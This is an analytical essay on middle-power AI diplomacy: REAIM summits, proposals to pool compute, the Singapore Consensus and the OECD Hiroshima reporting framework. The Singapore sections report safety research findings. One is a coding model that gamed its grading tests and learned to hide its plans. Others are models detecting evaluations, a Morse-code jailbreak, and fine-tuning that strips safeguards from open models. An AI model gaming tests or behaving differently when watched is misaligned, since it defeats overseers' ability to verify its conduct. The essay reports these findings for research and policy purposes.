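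The crisis thesis is hard to disprove if its supporters can explain every failure to agree by saying the crisis was too small. Chatham House had already described a "rare window" for international policy in June, after Mythos and before the hack. But Wilkinson and colleagues published their criteria in March, so they could not have fitted them to the July hack. The hack was a weak candidate by those criteria, and the weak international response is some evidence for the criteria.

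### What the sceptics predict

If meetings produce only declarations, we would expect the declarations to become broader and gain signatories, because signing requires nothing of governments, and companies and armies to carry on as before. The AI summits fit the first part of this prediction up to 2025, when the Paris statement covered more subjects than the Bletchley text and had about twice as many signatories.

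A series of summits on military AI, which middle powers have run from the start, fits less well. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second in 2024, and Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. About sixty countries endorsed each of the first two documents, although China endorsed only the first. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries endorsed the 2026 document, and that neither the United States nor China was among them. Both countries also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

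The sceptics' prediction about signatures is therefore wrong here. The documents typically contain uncontroversial commitments, such as obeying the laws of war, so the wording alone does not explain why so many governments stayed away. Horowitz and Kahn blame uncertainty about relations with Washington, which made governments reluctant to endorse principles that a great power might oppose. If they are right, signing can be politically risky even when the text binds nobody, and the 35 governments that endorsed it in 2026 took a small risk.

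Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to continue the summits whether or not the United States and China take part, and to use them to train officials and agree on practical rules. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) takes a similar position on civilian AI, preferring small meetings, especially of scientists, whose solutions larger gatherings can adopt later. Neither proposal yet answers the sceptics' doubt that meetings change conduct. Horowitz and Kahn describe armed forces adopting AI quickly under a patchwork of policies, or none. An army that changed how it tests or buys an AI system because of a REAIM document would be good evidence against the sceptics, but Horowitz and Kahn give no such example.

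## The view that middle powers must first pool their resources

Some people agree with the sceptics that developers and great powers can ignore a summit text without consequence, but they attribute this to the hosts' weakness. In their view, convening works only when the hosts hold something that developers or great powers need, such as a large market, a scarce component or a working alternative to American models. No middle power holds enough of these alone, so middle powers would have to pool their resources before negotiating.

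### Carney's speech at Davos

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for pooling in *Davos 2026*, his speech to the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026 (Carney, 2026). He said that great powers had turned trade, finance and supply chains into weapons against smaller countries. He argued that a country bargaining alone with a great power accepts whatever it can get and competes with its neighbours to be the most accommodating. He also said that all countries would be poorer if each tried to become self-sufficient, so he wanted them to share the cost of independence. He proposed different coalitions for different issues, an approach he called "variable geometry".

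In his only sentence on AI cooperation, Carney said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. He did not mention AI safety, but he made a relevant point when he said that countries earn the right to take principled stands by becoming less vulnerable to retaliation. Leicht expects Europe to give way under threats of retaliation, whereas Carney wants countries to reduce their vulnerability to such threats first.

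Middle powers moved faster to cooperate on trade and defence than on AI. By February Canada had joined an EU programme that finances military spending, and the EU was pressing ahead with trade deals with India and South America, according to Hindustan Times' *Squeezed by U.S. and China, the world’s middle powers are teaming up*. In the same article, Neil Melvin of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, wondered whether countries like Saudi Arabia could really be partners for European democracies or Canada.

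On 4 June, Carney launched a national AI strategy in which his government proposed a coalition of democracies that would pool "research, talent, compute and procurement power" as an alternative to the dominant companies, according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). Carney pointed to a deal that had already joined two national champions. Canada's Cohere had bought Germany's Aleph Alpha with the backing of both governments, creating a business worth about $20 billion with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to TAG24's *Canada PM Carney pushes back against US tech giants*.

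Days later, the US government showed why he was worried by ordering Anthropic to bar all non-Americans from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

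### A club to build models

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, took up Carney's appeal in *Capability club*, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The paper starts from the gap between the two great powers and everyone else. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 leading models, against 13 from all other countries. A middle power can get access to such models by depending on one of the two, but Washington has used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. Building a comparable model at home avoids that risk, but probably no middle power can afford it alone.

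ECFR therefore wants the EU to found a club with economies such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research into cheaper ways to reach the frontier of AI, perhaps through robotics. The research could grow into a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly. Members would also share computing power. The EU plans to build "gigafactories", data centres with up to 100,000 advanced AI chips, and ECFR proposes giving other members access in return for money and time on British or Canadian machines.

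Members would gain guaranteed access to capable models that neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw. Poorer countries would gain a third supplier, so they could ask for better terms from American and Chinese companies.

### A coalition beside Pax Silica

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers not to compete at the frontier in every area of AI. It estimates that even a narrower effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding instruments can provide tens of billions. It recommends concentrating on AI for robots, factories and infrastructure. China sells cheaper robots, but operators of hospitals, railways and power grids may refuse Chinese control systems at any price, and American platforms are less entrenched in these sectors than in offices.

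Europe, Japan and South Korea would form the core, and Canada, India, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Nordic countries could join later. Each would bring something different:

- **Japan** would bring industrial data and Noetra, a project with 44 investors that develops models for robots and other machines.
- **South Korea** would bring memory chips, telecommunications and competitive models. Its developers produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China.
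- **Europe** would bring finance and customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year.

Governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas like telecommunications and defence and let one another's suppliers compete for those orders, which would give companies revenue to borrow against. Members would get shared computing power and intellectual property in proportion to their contributions. Large allocations would need approval by a supermajority, so no single country could dominate or block them.

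Brookings bases its warning on two European projects. Airbus had a company, a balance sheet and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud network, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. If a meeting founded an AI coalition without money or a responsible body, the coalition would probably fail as Gaia-X did.

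Japan, South Korea and the EU already belong to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition of 24 signatories that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France initially objected. Brookings considers the coalition useful against Chinese pressure and wants the middle powers to stay in it while building their own capacity in models, data, cloud services and purchasing.

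Washington may not let governments take part in both Pax Silica and a joint project of their own. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it. The immediate target seems to have been a rival organisation that China launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined it and had also signed up to Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and its wording could cover a European–Japanese project too. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

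### What middle powers hold

The argument for pooling resources is strongest where the American AI industry depends on foreign suppliers, though each of the resources it depends on is harder to use than it looks.

| Asset | Main holders | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | The Netherlands, through ASML | US export rules reach some foreign equipment made with American technology |
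| High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | South Korea | Korean producers depend on sales to American chip companies |
| Chip materials, wafers and production equipment | Japan and Europe | Holding back supplies would invite retaliation |
| Public purchasing | The EU above all | Trade and procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers |
| Critical minerals and energy | Canada | The United States is Canada's largest customer |
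| Researchers | Canada and Europe | American companies hire them and buy their start-ups |

Brookings says that middle powers should not use their positions in the chip supply chain to apply pressure. The United States could respond by attaching conditions to chip sales and cloud contracts, or by using its security relationships. Brookings prefers making the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint.

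Some evidence suggests that threatening to withhold supplies can work. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, and the Trump administration later relaxed its controls on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Franklin (2026) attributes the reversal partly to a wish to ease tensions after the restrictions and partly to a wish to keep Nvidia dominant. But China is a great power with a near-monopoly on processing these metals, and it was asking for fewer controls, whereas middle powers that wanted safer models would be asking American companies to accept more.

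### Ottawa and Évian

Policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa on 16 June 2026 to discuss the International AI Safety Report, under rules that let reporters use what speakers said but not name them. One adviser argued that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked "the right chips", apparently meaning bargaining chips. The adviser wanted a middle-power coalition to supply them and complained that there had been little meaningful follow-up to Davos, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

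Another participant, back from California, said that several people working on frontier models distrusted the American government and so wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This account is second-hand, and the people are unnamed. If it is accurate, middle powers have sympathisers inside the companies, but sympathetic staff cannot make a company accept a foreign government's conditions.

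The next day, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, the heads of two of those companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked instead for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Amodei wanted it to cover controlled access to frontier models and chip trade that excluded China, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*, which relied on a CNBC report. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. His office did not respond to requests for comment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, so the claim rests on unnamed sources. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave a similar account of the other leaders on the record.

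Carney's reported remark does not necessarily contradict his Davos speech. Variable geometry allows a country to accept American leadership on safety standards while looking elsewhere for computing power. He spoke publicly that day about reducing dependence on a few providers, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

Washington can stop the release of a model, as it had just done, which would give an American-led coalition an advantage no middle-power club can match. Such a coalition could also bring benefits sooner. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries access to advanced American models, which their governments could use to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals did. But partners would keep that access only as long as Washington and the companies allowed it. Even Britain could not count on it, since an opinion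 column in The National, *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026), reported that Anthropic had that summer, for the first time, not given the British safety institute access to its latest model. The lunch also did not create the coalition. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it produced nothing binding.

### Safety or a third competitor

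One objection to pooling is that shared data centres produce more AI and do nothing to make it safer. ECFR's proposal is open to this objection because it would start with development and leave governance for later, on the practical grounds that countries like Japan and India currently care more about innovation than regulation. But a club formed on those terms has no safety agreement to fall back on when it lags behind. Franklin argues that the most dangerous kind of AI development is a desperate attempt to catch up. He had in mind a China that had lost a race to the United States, but the danger would also apply to a club that measured its success against American laboratories.

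The cost of frontier AI makes a serious third competitor unlikely. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU's tender for gigafactories offers up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while Canada's government has committed C$2 billion to computing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. These figures also weaken the case for pooling, because a group of middle powers that cannot afford to compete with American developers will not gain influence over them through its computing power.

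The one large case of pooling so far supports both points. On 30 October 2026 Canada became the 39th member of EuroHPC, the body through which European states buy supercomputers together. Its researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER, a machine in Germany that ranks fifth in the world, while Canada's best ranks 95th, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. EuroHPC has existed since 2018, has a budget of €8.2 billion and awards computing time through open calls. It does well on the three-part test as cooperation on computing, but it doesn't require any frontier developer to do anything differently. Leicht called joining an obvious step for middle powers, but said that Canada and Europe still depended on the United States.

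Middle powers may have more influence over AI safety through their markets than through computing power. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day. Singapore, Australia and the EU barred it on 12 March, while the US regulator still considered it safe to fly. The US grounded it on 13 March. Singapore and Australia could close their airspace to the aircraft even though they build no airliners. Franklin wants middle powers to use their AI markets similarly, by setting mandatory rules on transparency and incident reporting for every model sold there.

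But airlines could replace the 737 MAX with other aircraft, including those made by Airbus, which exists because European governments pooled their resources. A hospital that has built its work around one American model may have no good substitute, and a minister will hesitate to ban a system that hospitals cannot do without. A competing supplier could therefore make safety rules easier to enforce even if its own models were no safer than American ones. This seems the best argument for pooling, though the two 737 MAX crashes also gave regulators a clearer reason to act than any AI failure has.

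The substitute would also have to be independent of the United States, and current projects are only partly independent. Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and JUPITER also uses Nvidia chips, so Washington could still restrict supplies. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, supporting manufacturers such as Samsung and Japan's Rapidus, and keeping openly available models as a fallback. It concedes that these measures would not close the gap in frontier computing, but argues that they would make it harder for one supplier or government to halt the most important systems.

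Canada has begun to connect shared capacity to safety rules. Around the time it joined EuroHPC, its government floated an international "technology stability board" for frontier models, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said it might come about through the G7 or G20. The proposed board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which has no legal power over its members and relies on national regulators, including American ones, to implement its standards. A technology board without the United States would depend on its members' willingness to keep a model out of their markets. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand that a provider withdraw a general-purpose model. Canada has no equivalent, because its AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

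## Does Singapore's research agenda outlast the meetings?

Singapore has no large market to close and no chips to withhold. Since 2025 it has instead sought influence by bringing scientists from rival countries together to agree on which AI safety problems most need research. They produced the Singapore Consensus, first published in May 2025 and followed by a second edition in July 2026. It is a favourable case for the view that repeated meetings build coordination, because the organisers held the meeting again and revised the text. If even this work has had no effect outside the meetings, that view is much harder to defend.

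### How scientists wrote the first edition

More than 100 academics, company researchers and officials met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, less than three months after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. Singapore published the Singapore Consensus on 8 May, according to its AI safety institute's page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) names every contributor and describes how they wrote it. A planning committee of eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, prepared a draft for the participants to discuss. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's institute and NIST, the US standards agency. The participants, who came from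 11 countries, commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to keep the points of broad agreement.

The organisers made agreement easier in two ways. Contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's participation did not commit OpenAI to anything. The text also covers only technical research on making AI more trustworthy, not policy research, so nobody had to say whether governments should regulate. Following the mutual-interest argument of Bucknall and colleagues, the writers identified problems on which rivals lose little by sharing results. They had in mind something like the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing for orders.

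Xue told Euronews (2025) that the text was a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, said OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had sent people because they wanted to share their safety concerns. Both men sat on the planning committee, so neither was neutral.

### Three areas of research

The International AI Safety Report describes what scientists know about the risks of AI, and the Consensus lists what they still need to find out. The 2025 edition of the Consensus sorted these questions into three areas.

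Assessing risk means working out how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. One of the hardest problems is finding abilities that testers did not think to look for. One AI system consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users wrote their requests in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. *The Singapore Consensus* concludes that existing tests cannot show that a system lacks a given harmful ability. It calls for more efficient ways to infer that a system has a rare or suppressed ability without having to find the exact prompt that reveals it.

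**Building trustworthy systems** covers deciding what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying the result. The first step is hard because developers train models to raise a score, and a model can learn to raise it without doing what the developers wanted. In one documented case, a coding model found flaws in the tests used to grade it, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. One line of research would have the system treat its user's goal as uncertain and keep learning about it, so that it has less reason to keep pursuing a badly chosen score.

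**Monitoring and intervening after deployment** covers how people watch a system in use and step in if something goes wrong, as well as tracking how AI spreads through the economy. The 2025 text gave a single paragraph to helping society withstand and recover from AI failures.

### Why Singapore hosts

Singapore's government wants its companies to adopt AI and treats safety as a condition for adoption. The 2025 text presents safety research as a way to help people "embrace AI with confidence" while leaving the most room for innovation and avoiding a public backlash. Singaporean ministers make much the same argument at home.

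Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, explained the strategy in September 2026 at a forum for strengthening ties between Singapore and China. He said Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value rather than try to accumulate AI capacity. His model was the country's financial centre, which grew without a large domestic market because foreign companies and investors could operate there with confidence. He also said that countries need not regulate AI in the same way if they share enough common ground on evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and communication, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

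A country with this strategy will run much of its economy on other countries' models. It therefore has an equally direct interest in the safety of those models and in staying on good terms with American and Chinese suppliers. A meeting of scientists serves both interests because they can list research problems without accusing or restricting anyone.

Hosting has also given Singaporean officials material for diplomacy. At the UN in September 2026, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). These proposals go well beyond research, and he could have made them without the Consensus. But Singapore's government staff have spent more than a year editing scientists' views on testing, so the government can probably make such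 proposals in more detail than most others can.

This self-interest makes the work more likely to continue. Singapore would still need safe foreign models after media attention fades, when a host that convened only for prestige might lose interest.

### What changed in 2026

Josephine Teo got the updated list she had asked for in New Delhi. Scientists met again in Singapore on 18 and 19 May, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It substantially revises the previous edition, dropping the separate sections on the science of measurement and on targeted editing of models. Each part now opens with a note on what has changed, which methods help and what remains difficult.

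The most visible change was that societal resilience grew from one paragraph into a fourth research area. The contributors said that increasing accidents and misuse showed that prevention alone was not enough. New models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and sexual deepfakes had spread widely. Resilience research covers how to patch software faster, share incident reports, screen orders for synthetic DNA and identify AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) online.

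The problem of hidden abilities had also become worse. In 2025, testers missed abilities mostly because they failed to ask the right question. By 2026, some models could recognise tests and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked on being in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not reliably show whether the model would behave as intended elsewhere. Contributors therefore asked for tests that models cannot distinguish from real use, and for secure access for outside testers.

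The 2026 edition also has a guide for officials that sorts the research by policy field:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- models whose weights anyone can download
- loss of control, including developers' use of AI to supervise AI

The guide is more useful to a ministry than the original list because it separates fields that need more research from fields where existing knowledge is not being applied. On child safety, for example, the contributors judged the science comparatively mature and the main obstacles to be standards and adoption. A minister who read that entry might ask companies why they had not used the available tools instead of commissioning another study.

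A companion report on AI agents comes closest to giving companies instructions. Companies released many more agents in 2025 than before, and the contributors found that doubts about reliability and security were holding customers back. The report sets out ten principles, grouped by the stage at which each matters most.

| Stage | Principles | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability | An agent has only the access its task needs, people can tell which agent acted and on whose authority, and a log records its actions |
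| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability | Developers find an agent's limits before release, attack it to expose weaknesses and study how errors spread between agents |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight | Operators notice when an agent drifts from its instructions, can follow what it is doing and can stop it |

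Under least privilege, an agent that books travel might have access to a calendar and a payment card but not the company's email archive. For each principle, the writers compared official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU with practices that developers described. They called their findings exploratory because there is less agreement on agents than in older fields, and some principles, especially those about groups of agents, rest on unsettled research.

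These changes support one prediction by advocates of repeated meetings, that texts should become more specific. Unlike the September 2026 statement, Singapore's text became more specific with American and Chinese scientists present. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the scientists were not negotiating for their governments and gave up nothing by being precise.

### Who took part

The table shows how the meeting's membership changed, listing the main organisations in each group of contributors. The 2025 list comes from *The Singapore Consensus* and the 2026 list from Singapore AISI.

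| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-owned developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese research bodies | Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of AI | Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
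| Foreign institutes and public bodies | UK, Japanese and Korean institutes, France's INESIA, EU AI Office | UK, Japanese and Korean institutes, EU AI Office, India's IT ministry |
| US public bodies | New York City's technology office | None |

No US federal agency appears on either list. The closest link in 2026 was Elham Tabassi, a former chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, who took part for the Brookings Institution. Federal work still influenced the text. The 2025 draft drew on work by NIST, and the companion report refers to a standards initiative on agents from NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US institute.

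The US institute's absence did not keep the American companies away, which is some evidence that a middle power can bring frontier developers to a meeting without Washington's help. But the institute is the government body those companies work with on testing at home, and nobody from it has had to defend the Singapore priorities to colleagues or build them into its tests.

Chinese participation grew at the same time. The 2025 text had contributors from Chinese universities and laboratories but none from a large Chinese company. A year later, four of China's biggest companies took part, along with an academy under the country's industry ministry. Two of the eight planners in 2025 were from Chinese institutions, as were five of the fourteen steering committee members in 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also supplied a lead writer and two members of the secretariat.

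Alibaba's presence matters because, like Meta, it publishes the weights of many of its models. DeepSeek has done more than almost any other company to spread capable Chinese models this way, but it appears on neither list.

### One problem across both editions

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, it can also add filters and watch for misuse. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can delete the filters or train the model a little further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this retraining, and both editions of the Consensus report on their progress.

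In 2025 *The Singapore Consensus* reported that a few dozen steps of retraining could often undo the best available protections. Each step is one small update to the model's weights, so a few dozen take little time. The paper suggested that researchers look at the earliest and longest stage of training, when a model acquires most of its knowledge.

By 2026, the problem of retraining that removes safeguards had its own section. The contributors estimated that openly available models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, which makes the safeguards more important. They cited a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps of retraining. The 2025 figure was a few dozen steps, but the difference does not show a tenfold improvement, because the 2025 figure covered many kinds of protection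 and the 2026 figure covered only methods for removing knowledge, tested by researchers who had not invented them.

Work on the earliest stage of training was more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data, and the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models protected later. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities this works for, or how to filter data accurately at the scale of the largest models. According to Singapore AISI, few developers test what their open models could do after deliberate harmful retraining, although doing so needs no scientific breakthrough.

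This result is weak evidence that the meeting changed anyone's research. The 2025 Consensus had recommended research in this direction, but O'Brien and colleagues published their paper only three months later, in August 2025, and a project of that size would have begun earlier. Stephen Casper of MIT, a co-author of the paper, also helped write the Consensus in both years, so the agenda recorded a direction that some of its own writers were already pursuing. That is normal for a scientific consensus, and the agenda may still have helped other laboratories decide what to study.

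### Whether anyone has paid for it

A research agenda has an effect when somebody funds the research. Neither edition announces a fund, a call for proposals or a joint laboratory, though the 2026 contributors hoped that their work would "inform research funding". The conference's own page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes the text as a foundation for conversations and a spur to international collaboration, but names no project that came out of it.

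At a roundtable during a Singapore technology conference, officials from several countries acknowledged the Singapore Consensus as important for future discussions, according to the Singapore digital ministry's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, on the OECD's website, Singaporean officials argued that the Consensus gives governments a shared research roadmap and a common language. Both accounts come from the host government, and praise at a roundtable doesn't commit anyone to act.

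Singapore's safety institute has done practical work that fits the agenda, including a joint test of AI agents with South Korea. It also ran a challenge in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested whether AI applications leak private data in English and regional languages, and found that protection was inconsistent, according to Singapore AISI. The Consensus recommends safety tests in many languages, but Singapore held its first such challenge in late 2024, before the Consensus existed, so it would probably have held another one anyway.

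The most promising link is a proposal from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. On 28 October 2026 he told a virtual meeting of leaders that countries should set up an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Both editions of the Consensus recommend shared incident reporting, but the idea may have come from elsewhere. The OECD's Secretary-General also recommended it in New Delhi, and the July attack on Hugging Face could have prompted any government to propose it. If the pilot starts and developers file reports, it will be the first item on the agenda to become a working international system.

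In global health, a list of research priorities did attract money. In December 2015 the World Health Organization, which cannot order anyone to do research, published a short list of diseases that could cause epidemics and had few or no vaccines or treatments. In January 2017 Germany, Japan, Norway and two charities put $460 million into CEPI, a new fund for epidemic vaccines. CEPI chose its first three targets, Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah virus, from the WHO's list. The three states that contributed had the kind of weight that middle powers have in AI.

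The Singapore list would be harder to use this way. It covers dozens of problems without ranking or costing them, and the 2026 contributors admitted they did not all agree on which should come first. The WHO's donors had also just seen Ebola kill more than 11,000 people in West Africa. But middle powers could copy the method without a disaster. A small group of governments could pick two or three problems from the Consensus, such as safeguards that survive retraining, and fund teams in several countries to work on them. This would cost far less than a frontier model.

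### Better methods and missing incentives

In 2025 the contributors called technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient". The edition that Singapore AISI published a year later went further, with some of the sharper criticism of AI companies in any text that those companies' staff helped to prepare. Although it describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, its contributors wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that a lack of science was not necessarily the main obstacle to managing risk. They argued that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them.

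Sexual deepfakes are an example of a problem that research alone can't solve. Developers know how to keep abusive images out of training data and how to block requests to undress people in photographs. Most reputable companies with closed models block such requests, but some commercial providers still lacked effective safeguards. Scientists can't make those companies adopt safeguards by meeting, and xAI restricted Grok's images in response to regulators.

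Outside testing has the same problem. In 2025 the contributors wanted systems that let independent testers examine a model without seeing its secrets and without the company knowing exactly what they test. They said such systems were possible but not yet built. The 2026 contributors reported firm academic agreement that testers need deeper access, but said companies had not put in place all that engineers could build. Two Anthropic researchers contributed that year, but this did not settle how the company treats outside testers, since it reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute that summer.

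The contributors also asked governments for help, writing that researchers need more information about what happens inside AI companies and that only policymakers can require companies to report it. The research agenda therefore depends on regulation, a subject its organisers left out to reach agreement.

### The three-part test

The Consensus meets the first condition, that work continues after the meeting. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee returned in 2026, and six others joined them. Casper and Sören Mindermann, who helped coordinate the first edition, were lead writers of the second. The second edition did more than reissue a declaration, and it had a secretariat of seven, four of them from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. But the Consensus depends on one host. If a future Singaporean government stopped supplying the staff, no treaty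 or international body would oblige anyone else to take over.

There is little evidence that the Consensus has changed how developers behave. Companies sent researchers, and some described their practices for the companion report. Without it, they might not have presented those practices alongside those of Chinese competitors. Nobody has shown that a developer altered a release, ran an extra test or opened its models to outsiders because of the Consensus. The 2026 contributors noted that some companies had recently revised their safety frameworks after models crossed the risk thresholds in them, which is hardly what a shared agenda on thresholds should produce. OpenAI had a researcher on the list of contributors in July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. The companion report was too new to have prevented the attack. The next year will be a fairer test of the report's principles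 on limiting access and stopping agents.

Anyone can read both editions of the Consensus, see who contributed and compare what they reported about a problem in each year, such as the safeguards on open models. That is more than most summits allow. But nobody has promised to work on any item by any date, so outsiders have no commitments to verify. Funders and developers could change that without waiting for a third meeting. Funders could name the section of the Consensus that a grant addresses, and developers could publish the results of tests of harmful retraining before they release an open model.

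## Does the OECD reporting framework change what developers do?

Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, to start international talks on generative AI. Leaders launched these talks, called the Hiroshima Process, at their Hiroshima summit that May, and the talks produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, has invited companies to answer a questionnaire on how they apply the code, and has published their answers. These companies describe their own conduct under their own names, unlike the scientists behind the Singapore Consensus, so any effect of convening on developers should be easier to find here.

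### From a code to a questionnaire

G7 leaders issued the code on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *Hiroshima AI Process*, published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, summarises the code's eleven actions. Under the code, developers should look for risks before release, watch for weaknesses afterwards, report publicly on their systems, share information about incidents, adopt risk-management policies, secure their systems and help users recognise AI-generated content. The remaining actions concern safety research, global challenges such as health and climate, technical standards, and safeguards for training data.

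The code had no way to check whether anyone followed it, so in its first months it was a declaration in the sense defined at the start. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 agreed at Trento to ask the OECD for a way to monitor companies that chose to apply the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, including AI developers, start-ups and firms that sell compliance audits, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). It launched the final version on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

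That timing could have ended the framework, since the United States refused to sign the Paris statement the same week. But in June 2025 the leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, drew on the Hiroshima Process again in an AI adoption plan they agreed in Canada. The American government had little reason to object, because the framework puts no duty on any state, and companies may ignore it.

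Japan also recruited countries outside the G7. It founded a Friends Group in May 2024, which had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, and a Partners' Community of companies and institutions, which had 38 members. Both have met in Tokyo. Members of the Friends Group support the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process but do not commit to applying them to companies at home, so the group's size is better evidence of goodwill than of coordination.

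### How reporting works

An organisation may report if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is none of these, so Alibaba and DeepSeek could not take part from there. The OECD defines advanced AI so broadly that a small consultancy can qualify.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the most thorough independent assessment, describe the original questionnaire. It had 39 questions under seven headings:

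1. identifying and evaluating risk
2. managing risk and securing information
3. transparency about advanced systems
4. governance and incident management
5. marking AI-generated content
6. safety research
7. benefits for people and the world

A few questions needed only a yes or no. For most, the organisation chose how much to write and whether to describe one model or the whole company.

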